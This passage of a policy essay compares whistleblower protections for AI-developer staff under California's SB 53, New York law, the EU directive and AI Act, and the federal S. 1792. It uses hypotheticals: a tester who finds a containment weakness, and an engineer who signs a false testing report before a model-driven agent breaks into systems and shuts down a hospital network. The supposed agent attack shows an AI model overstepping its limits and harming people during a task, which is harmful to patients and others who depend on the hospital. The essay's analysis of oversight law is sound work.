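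From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly report on warnings from covered employees, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The first report should give some idea of whether people use the law, although, like the SEC's count of tips, it can't include anyone who stayed silent.

### What she can win

SB 53 uses the same two-step test for retaliation as Sarbanes-Oxley. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

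A dismissed employee can also ask for an injunction while her case continues. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and must consider whether the dismissal will deter her colleagues from speaking up. The company can't suspend the order by appealing. This may be the law's most useful remedy, because an engineer who gets her job back within weeks can keep monitoring the problem she reported. Without an injunction, she might wait years for a decision. John Barnett's claim against Boeing was still undecided after seven years.

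California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, far less than the fines of up to $1 million for each of the other violations of SB 53. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002 percent of that revenue. LawAI accepts that a retaliation suit might still deter a company, since an employee who sues could win damages as well as an injunction.

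SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent protected disclosures, a rule similar to the SEC's ban on silencing clauses. It covers only protected disclosures, so a clause that stops the tester from warning the public, or from reporting a danger likely to injure 20 people, doesn't violate it. Developers must also remind covered employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice or by writing to them every year.

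### Who narrowed the bill

The bill originally protected contractors. The Assembly committee's analysis, dated September 11, 2025, lists the removal of that protection among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm. As a result, a developer that discovers a containment weakness before anything escapes generally has no incident to report, so a tester can't accuse it of hiding one.

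Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported the bill. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) argues that the late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Winshell also reports that opponents had objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions.

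Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, has given little explanation for the changes. His spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*) that they came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Twelve days after the last amendments, Wiener told the newspaper he couldn't recall many of the details. His office later declined to say who had asked for which changes.

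The law's effects are a better defence of it. Before SB 53, California protected only reports of unlawful activity, so the tester would have had no protection for an accurate warning about a lawful danger, even if many lives were at stake. LawAI says SB 53 significantly increased the number of safety problems that employees can report. Governor Newsom had also vetoed Wiener's more ambitious AI safety bill the year before, so he may have been willing to sign only a weaker one.

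"Illusion" is therefore too strong a word for what safety staff received, though it is closer to the truth for contractors. Developers often hire contractors to attack models in search of flaws or to run safety evaluations, and these contractors are as likely as employees to find a leaking test environment. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but she would have to risk her contract first. Since the change, California has encouraged outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law setting up a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but SB 53's protection from retaliation doesn't cover evaluators' staff.

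### New York's older and broader law

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers private employers in every industry. It protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report something they reasonably believe to be illegal or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The law has no 50-person threshold for harm, and LawAI reads it as covering significant harm to even one person.

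If the tester works in New York, she has a good case. A weakness that could let an agent attack a hospital is a danger to public safety even if nobody can estimate the damage. She may have to explain why the danger is specific, so she should describe what the agent could reach and how, rather than warn about AI in general. She must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer and allow it time to correct the problem before she goes to a public body, unless the danger is imminent and serious or a cover-up is likely. In the example, her managers already know and have chosen to wait.

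The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Mondaq, it will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents, and will let the state attorney general sue those that don't. Employees will therefore have more kinds of violations to report, while the general law already covers dangers that break no rule.

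In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure website. She can already bring cases under state data security law and a federal law against computer hacking, so she didn't have to wait for the RAISE Act. Her request covers a broader range of conduct than most employees can report under California's law.

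However, people who accept an invitation to report aren't necessarily protected. A tester employed in San Francisco can use the New York attorney general's website, but New York's law probably won't cover her job. SB 53 won't cover her warning either if it concerns only a danger, because the law specifies California's attorney general. She would be safer reporting to California's attorney general first.

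### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum protections that each member country must put into national law. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the directive to people who report breaches of the Act. They can report to national authorities or to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Office runs its own confidential channel. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), two of whom advised on the channel, describe it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* as the first in the world to specialise in AI.

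The directive protects reports of breaches. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep their models adequately secure, so a containment weakness that breaks no American statute may still breach those duties. The tester needs only reasonable grounds to believe that it does, and the directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach. A tester employed in Paris would probably be protected. If the developer's model is not capable enough to fall under these duties, she would have to find another EU rule that the weakness breaks.

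The directive covers far more people than SB 53. It includes contractors and their staff, shareholders, trainees and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report. LawAI notes that SB 53 leaves out relatives, which could matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. For example, a company that is barred from retaliating against a tester could still deny her husband a promotion.

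In court, an EU whistleblower has to show only that she made a report and then suffered harm. The employer must prove that the two were unconnected. The directive also protects whistleblowers who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects going to the press.

These rights depend on national employment law, so they give much less protection to someone who works in California. She can write to the AI Office about a model sold in Europe, and the Office can use what she sends, but she probably can't sue an American employer under French law for firing her in San Francisco.

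### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on May 15, 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any employer, so both a nurse who reports a dangerous diagnostic system and a researcher at OpenAI could use it. Whistleblowers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, a member of Congress or a manager.

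The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. A violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal government whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts applying it have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The tester could rely on a danger to one hospital without showing that more than 50 people might be hurt or naming a statute that her employer had broken.

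The words about responding appropriately are a bigger problem. Gitau and colleagues say that no other federal whistleblower law contains them and that they would require an employee to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill also protects someone who reasonably believes that she is describing a violation. The tester therefore wouldn't have to prove that waiting until after the release was inappropriate. But the company could show the court a plan to fix the weakness in three weeks and argue that no reasonable person would have objected to it.

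She may also be unprotected if her manager fires her for being difficult on the same day she tells him about the weakness. When she told him, the company had not yet failed to respond to anything, so her warning may not have described an AI violation. She could argue that firing her was itself an inappropriate response, but that failure would have come after her report. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would solve this.

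The tester might avoid this problem by using the bill's other category, security vulnerabilities, which the bill covers regardless of how dangerous they are or what managers did about them. Her finding belongs in this category if the weakness could also let an outsider get hold of the model. A tester whose finding fits both categories should describe both problems in her report.

### Remedies and waivers under the bill

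An employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the Department hadn't decided it within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

Gitau and colleagues list a time limit of six years from the retaliation or three years from when the employee learned the key facts, whichever is later, with an outer limit of ten years. Those limits apply to the court case, which she can bring only after filing a complaint with the Department. The bill borrows the procedure for that complaint from AIR21, the aviation law, which allows only 90 days to file. Unless Congress clarifies the text, an employee who relies on the longer limits could miss this deadline and lose her claim.

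The bill also stops any contract from waiving these rights, including an agreement that requires arbitration first. A dismissed researcher would therefore be able to put her evidence before a jury in open court instead of in private arbitration. But the bill doesn't forbid companies from keeping silencing clauses in their contracts, and an employee who reads such a clause and takes it as binding will never find out that it is unenforceable. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's rule, which lets the regulator penalise a company for the wording itself.

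They also want the bill to mention equity, since courts disagree about whether back pay includes unvested shares. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported data, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, an engineer out of work for a year would receive about $480,000 to $620,000 in double back pay. That would roughly replace one year's full pay, but none of the shares that would have vested later. If the court counted equity too, she would receive about $1.1 million.

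Some of their other proposals concern people and reports that the bill leaves out:

- Staff of outside evaluators have no claim against a developer that retaliates against them, because they don't work for it.
- Reports that a company has broken a state AI law, such as SB 53, don't count as reports of a violation.
- The bill doesn't mention visas, so a foreign researcher who loses her job may also have to leave the country.

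A company that retaliates would have to pay the employee but would not face a separate fine. Gitau and colleagues suggest a penalty of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum under their proposal would be at least 500 times California's.

### Eighteen months in Congress

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 whistleblower and AI groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the committee had taken no recorded action on the bill as of June 2026.

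That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment extended the protections to contractors, but Grassley's original text already included them.

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, which also included whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that they split the draft into smaller bills because it touched the work of as many as eight committees. Eleven of these bills passed the House science committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules for the largest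 models are in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

The package could also have taken protection away. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office said that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Much of SB 53's protection depends on the duties it imposes on developers. If Congress removed the duty to follow a safety framework, a Californian employee could no longer report a breach of it, even if the section on whistleblowers remained in force.

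In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can stop. The bill was still pending in November, according to Legal 500, which doesn't name an objector or give a reason. Other AI bills met public objections in September. On September 16, Rand Paul, a Republican, stopped a bill that would have required an emergency shutdown switch in advanced AI systems. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that he wanted Congress to understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors' prescription software would need a switch. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat.

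Paul's argument applies only partly to S. 1792, because the bill sets no rules for building or running AI systems. A senator could still object to its breadth, since it covers most employers and defines artificial intelligence very loosely. Limiting it to frontier developers would address that objection, but the nurse would lose her protection.

Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire. At the start of December, negotiators were still working on the defence bill, and the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive had added a fight about chip exports to the talks. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, so that it would override only weaker state laws. If the whistleblower amendment doesn't survive in the defence bill, its supporters will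 have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and Coons's support should help.

### The same warning under four laws

The table assumes that the tester works where the law applies, reasonably believes what she reports, and sends it to an authority the law recognises.

| | Employee | Contractor | Outside evaluator's employee | What could defeat her claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
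| SB 53 | Protected if she works on safety risks | Generally not protected | Not protected | She can't show a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property |
| New York's general law | Protected | Protected | Unclear | She didn't try to tell her employer first and had no excuse |
| EU directive and AI Act | Probably protected | Probably protected | Probably protected | She can't connect the weakness to an EU rule |
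| S. 1792, if Congress passes it | Protected | Protected | Protected only from her own employer | Managers had already responded reasonably |

Today, an employee in New York can report the weakness with more confidence than one in San Francisco, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters. S. 1792 would narrow the difference. It would do less for evaluators, even though the White House accord of September relies on outside auditors. An evaluator's employee could sue her own firm for dismissing her over a report, but she would have no claim against a developer that responded by cancelling the firm's access to its models.

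### Protection without awards or leniency

The whistleblower sections of SB 53 and the text of S. 1792 contain no awards, leniency for participants or non-admission terms. New York's general law and the EU directive compensate people for retaliation but don't pay them for information. Mondaq's summary of the RAISE Act describes disclosure duties and lawsuits by the attorney general, but no reward for employees.

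An insider who wants an award has to find a different law that the company has broken. Legal 500 points to the False Claims Act and the SEC's programme, giving the example of companies that exaggerate their use of AI. The tester might have a case under one of those laws if her employer had told investors or a federal agency that its test environment was secure, but probably not if it had said nothing about the environment.

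Gitau and colleagues suggest that a court could make shares vest early for a whistleblower who suffers retaliation, which they compare to the SEC's whistleblower awards. But the shares would compensate her for a loss, and a whistleblower who suffered no retaliation would receive nothing.

The lack of leniency matters less under SB 53 than it would in securities law, because the act's penalties for breaking its safety rules apply to developers. A tester who signed a report calling the environment safe faces little legal risk under SB 53. She may face more under fraud law if the company showed her report to investors or a government customer, and none of these whistleblower laws guarantees her any leniency in a fraud case.

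The Assembly committee's summary of SB 53 lists no equivalent, for companies' incident reports, of the FDA's rule that a safety report isn't necessarily an admission. The bill does exempt incident reports from public records requests, so an injured person's lawyer can't simply ask the state for a copy. That may reassure a company that fears lawsuits, but the lawyer could still demand the report from the company once a case begins.

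## What a cooperation agreement for an AI developer's employee would need to contain

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers leniency to an employee who shares the blame for a safety failure, so her lawyer would have to negotiate it in a cooperation agreement. No published model of such an agreement seems to exist for an AI developer's staff.

In a hypothetical case, a safety engineer works in San Francisco for a large, privately owned AI developer. Her team runs 200 tests of whether a new model, working as an agent, will break into computers without permission. While 40 tests are still unfinished, her manager asks her to sign a report that calls the testing complete, and she signs. The company publishes a summary and sends the report to a federal department that is buying the model. The last 40 tests finish after the release, and in six of them the agent breaks in. The manager tells nobody.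 Three months later, an agent running on the model shuts down the network of a hospital in another state, at a cost of $30 million. The engineer wants to tell California's attorney general.

### What she risks today

The hospital's loss is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, so the law might not protect a warning about the danger alone. But SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the published summary may be one. She can therefore report a suspected violation, which gives her firmer protection from retaliation than if the company had disclosed the gap in its testing. Reporting a suspected violation also lets her use the federal trade-secret immunity, which covers only reports of that kind.

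| Risk | What helps her now | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret claims | Immunity for confidential reports to American officials or a lawyer | Reports to the press or a foreign regulator |
| NDA | SB 53 bars developers from enforcing contracts against protected reports | Disclosures that go beyond the violation |
| Computer-access law | She can open files that her job allows her to open | Using someone else's login, and possibly copying files |
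| Export controls | Briefing an American official in the United States is generally not an export | Sending controlled technical data abroad or to a foreign national |
| False statements | Nothing | Up to five years in prison for a false statement to the federal government, and possible fraud charges |
| Loss of equity | A lawsuit after the event | Unvested shares, and shares she can't sell |

Stealing trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. But prosecutors must prove that the thief intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. That hardly describes an engineer who shows test results to an official. In a civil suit, the company might argue that she loses the immunity because it covers only disclosures made "solely" to report or investigate a violation,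 and she also wanted leniency. This argument looks weak, because evidence offered in return for leniency is still a report, but her agreement should state her purpose anyway.

The immunity does not cover disclosures to the EU's AI Office. Taking trade secrets to benefit a foreign government is a separate crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors seem unlikely to charge a sincere whistleblower with it, but she should keep technical secrets out of anything she sends to the AI Office.

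The immunity in *Title 18, §1833* of the U.S. Code does not excuse breaking into a system to collect evidence. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break the main federal hacking law by misusing information they are allowed to open. But if she logs in as her manager to find the six failed tests, she may commit a crime that the immunity doesn't cover. California's computer-crime law is broader and can apply to copying data without permission. She would be safer noting where the results are and letting investigators demand them.

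The engineer's most serious problem is the report she signed. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company that publicly misrepresents its safety tests. They think a prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster, because some American criminal laws are very broad, but they consider it highly uncertain whether the conduct is illegal. The engineer's position is worse because her report also went to a federal customer. If she stays silent, prosecutors may never examine the report.

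Her equity gives the company further leverage. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They also say that staff at private developers can often sell their shares, even vested ones, only in sales the company organises. A company could therefore leave her shares untouched but exclude her from the next sale.

She also has to be careful about reporting internally. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes OpenAI's reporting channels as running through its legal team. A bystander might accept that, but a participant who used a similar channel would be confessing to lawyers who represent her employer. The company could then give prosecutors her confession to earn credit for its own cooperation.

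### Who can promise what

California's attorney general can promise not to bring state charges or civil claims against the engineer. That promise does not bind federal prosecutors or the state where the hospital is, because each government can punish the same conduct under its own laws.

The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964) that if a state compels a witness to testify under an immunity order, federal prosecutors can't use her testimony, or evidence derived from it, against her. A voluntary interview carries no such protection, so an engineer who gives one can be worse off than one whom a court orders to testify.

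Federal promises also have gaps. An agreement with a US attorney's office often binds only that office, so hers should cover the whole Justice Department or name every office that might prosecute her. If the developer misled investors, the SEC would also have to sign. No official can stop the hospital from suing her, though it would probably prefer to sue the company, which has more money. Only the company can waive its contract claims or let her shares vest, and it has little reason to do either before it wants a settlement.

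Her lawyer should therefore approach the federal prosecutors and the attorney general together, describe the case without naming her, and ask both for the same terms. Those talks could take weeks while the model keeps running. Both authorities could first sign a one-page letter promising not to use an urgent safety warning against her. Her lawyer could then tell them the same day that agents running on this model break into other computers.

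### The terms

The draft below assumes that the engineer, the attorney general and the Justice Department all sign.

> She will describe the tests, the report and everyone's part in them, including her own. She may also report any other serious danger at the company, and the same protections will apply.

Limiting the subject keeps unrelated secrets out of the interview, and requiring her to describe her own part stops her from blaming everything on the manager. She may not need to reveal many secrets. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company's safety process might be a trade secret while its result, such as a finding of substantial risk, might not be. The second sentence is harder to apply, because she and the authorities may disagree later about whether a danger was serious enough to count.

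> The employee will not bring model weights or instructions for carrying out an attack. Investigators who need these will get them from the company and examine them on a computer with no network connection.

The agreement would need to bar the employee from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it. This term reduces the risk of theft and keeps her from breaking computer-crime law. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) deals with a similar problem, in which staff report to an outside inspector without giving away their employer's designs. It suggests limiting how much each employee may disclose, agreeing in advance on what the inspector may ask, and giving all employees visits of equal length so that a long conversation doesn't expose the informant. Investigators could protect an informant in the same way by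 interviewing the whole safety team.

Asking the company for files warns it and gives it time to delete them. A search warrant would give it less time, but investigators need evidence to get one, and the employee's account may be all they have.

> The authorities will not prosecute the employee for signing the report. They will not use her statements, or evidence found through them, against her. They will share her statements only with agencies that accept the same limits in writing.

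These limits are wider than the SEC's usual proffer terms, and prosecutors may refuse to agree to them before they have heard her. They might instead promise only not to prosecute her on the basis of what she discloses. Even the wider limits wouldn't stop a court from ordering the authorities to give her statements to the hospital's lawyers.

> She agrees that she knew 40 tests were unfinished when she signed. She does not agree that she broke the law or that the report caused the attack on the hospital.

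Refusing to admit anything would make her a poor witness. Here she admits the fact she knows but leaves open whether the company would have released the model without her signature, which nobody knows. The hospital would still have to prove that the report contributed to its loss. But her admission would help it prove that she was careless, and she may have to concede more under oath.

> She will testify truthfully whenever either authority asks. Her protection does not depend on the outcome of any case. The authorities will seek an order requiring the company to keep the tested version of the model.

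She has less reason to exaggerate if her protection doesn't depend on the verdict. The last sentence matters because developers replace their models quickly. Without the old version, nobody could rerun the 40 tests to check her account at a trial several years later.

If the company dismisses her for reporting, the attorney general will support her request for reinstatement. Neither authority will settle unless the company waives its claims against her, lets her shares vest on schedule and lets her sell them on the same terms as other staff.

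This is the weakest term. If the company fights the case to the end, there is no settlement in which to protect her shares. The authorities may also be reluctant to delay a safety improvement over one employee's pay. And the company can say it dismissed her for signing a false report, though a jury might doubt that if the manager who asked her to sign it still worked there.

A visa holder would need immigration protection, which California can't grant. Gitau and colleagues propose that the federal government let whistleblowers stay and work for up to two years if retaliation threatens their immigration status, with renewals while their complaint is pending.

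> The agreement ends if a judge finds that she knowingly lied about something important, hid evidence or gave the company's secrets to anyone this agreement does not name. An honest mistake does not end it.

A judge should decide whether the employee has breached the agreement, because prosecutors might be tempted to declare a breach when a witness disappoints them. The authorities will probably insist on using her statements against her after a breach, which would leave her worse off than if she had never spoken. The ban on telling others would also be hard to accept if the authorities took her evidence and did nothing while the model attacked more hospitals.

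### What the published proposals support

Advocates disagree about that last problem. Gitau and colleagues would protect someone who goes to the public in any of three situations:

- Earlier reports have brought no adequate action within a reasonable time.
- The danger is imminent and serious.
- Official channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

They would exclude classified information. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) decline to recommend protecting public disclosure because it has no precedent in the United States, rather than because of any harm publication might do. Ganz and Koch worked on both documents, which appeared in July 2026. As a compromise, the engineer's agreement could let her go to a named congressional committee if the authorities had not acted within 30 days.

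There is more agreement about secrets and contracts. In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says that no contract should be able to waive a whistleblower's protection. Wilson and colleagues would extend the trade-secret immunity to disclosures about serious risks even when no law has been broken, as long as the information goes only to oversight bodies. They quote an anonymous AI employee who believed that reporting through a government channel would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

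Danger from lawful conduct is also hard to prove. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that experts disagree widely about AI risks, which may make a "substantial and specific danger" hard to establish. It cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would cover more of the warnings given honestly, but it could also cover almost any disclosure about a powerful model.

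Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that between 20 and 33 percent of a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. These were famous cases in which the whistleblower got the information out, so the share may differ among whistleblowers generally. It is still large enough to matter, yet none of the paper's ten recommendations offers participants leniency.

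| Term | Who supports it | Limit or disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret immunity for lawful dangers | Wilson and colleagues | Disclosures to oversight bodies only |
| Immunity for making a protected report | Ganz and Koch | It doesn't clearly cover what the employee did before reporting |
| Back pay that includes equity | Gitau and colleagues; Ganz and Koch | The company pays only after the employee wins |
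| Awards of at least 10 to 30 percent of penalties | Beri and Baker | The federal AI bill contains no awards |
| Leniency for participants | None of these proposals | |

The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress usually creates awards when it passes broad standards for an industry, which it had not done for AI. Without such standards, there are few penalties to share with whistleblowers. Awards may come sooner for exposing breaches of export controls. Cleary Gottlieb reports that members of both chambers introduced bills in 2025 to reward people who do so.

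### Leaks, grudges and careless signatures

Companies worry that protected employees will give away secrets, and LawAI takes this concern seriously. If a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one of the rival's engineers, and published details of a dangerous capability could help criminals reproduce it. LawAI therefore proposes protecting reports to a designated government office that can handle them securely.

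Wilson and colleagues think the fear may be exaggerated, because they know of few whistleblowers who harmed a company by revealing its trade secrets. In those cases, they say, the secret was part of the wrongdoing, as at Theranos, whose blood tests didn't work. Their organisations support whistleblowers or campaign for AI regulation, which may influence their view. The record of other industries is also weak evidence about model weights, which a thief could use immediately. Banning employees from bringing weights to the interview is therefore safer than relying on the good record of past whistleblowers. Someone could still hack the government office, so investigators should keep as little technical material as they can.

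Poor performers might report to save their jobs, as many did in the Hamburg experiment. Gitau and colleagues, and Ganz and Koch, support a popular proposal that could make this worse by having courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. An employee who expects to be dismissed next month could file a report this week, and the company would then have to show that it had another reason for the dismissal. A company with written records of poor work could do that, but a start-up that keeps few records might struggle.

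A bad motive doesn't make a report false. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seemed to have a grudge, and at least 87 percent seemed to have some moral motive, so many had both. Ganz and Koch would protect reports regardless of motive. Beri and Baker add that how often false reports succeed matters more for compliance than how many are made. Leniency is harder to abuse than job protection because the applicant has to confess to wrongdoing, so an engineer with bad performance reviews gains nothing from it if she has done nothing wrong.

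Leniency might, however, make engineers more willing to sign false reports. Suppose an engineer would get a $12,000 bonus for signing, but there is a 20 percent chance that the truth would come out and she would face a $100,000 penalty. Her expected penalty is $20,000, so she refuses. Now suppose she could escape all punishment by confessing first, and thinks she would manage this half the time. Her expected penalty falls to $10,000, so she signs. If confessing after the harm only halved the penalty, her expected penalty would be $15,000, and she would refuse again.

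This is a reason to offer full protection before anyone is hurt and less afterwards. The engineer in the hypothetical came forward after the attack on the hospital, so the authorities might spare her prosecution but bar her from signing safety reports for two years. But other engineers in her position would then have less reason to come forward, and the model might attack a second hospital while they hesitated. Leniency also makes it riskier for the manager to ask for a false signature, because the person who signs can later trade her evidence for protection. Nobody has measured which effect is larger at AI developers.

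### Whether officials could judge the report

The attorney general's lawyers may not understand the tests. Ganz and Koch say that agencies receiving AI reports need technical experts or ready access to them. They also want deadlines for responding to reports, and cite the EU directive, which requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Agencies also need enough staff. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort through tens of thousands of tips a year. Outside evaluators could help, but many depend on developers for access to models, so the attorney general should check which developers an expert has worked with.

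The engineer's report would be easier to judge than most because investigators could check it without deciding whether the model was safe enough to release. They would have to find out whether 40 tests were still running when she signed a report that called them complete, and the dates on the test files could show that. An expert could then rerun the tests on the preserved model. If a colleague reported that a fully tested model was still too dangerous to release, officials would need to be able to assess the model itself.
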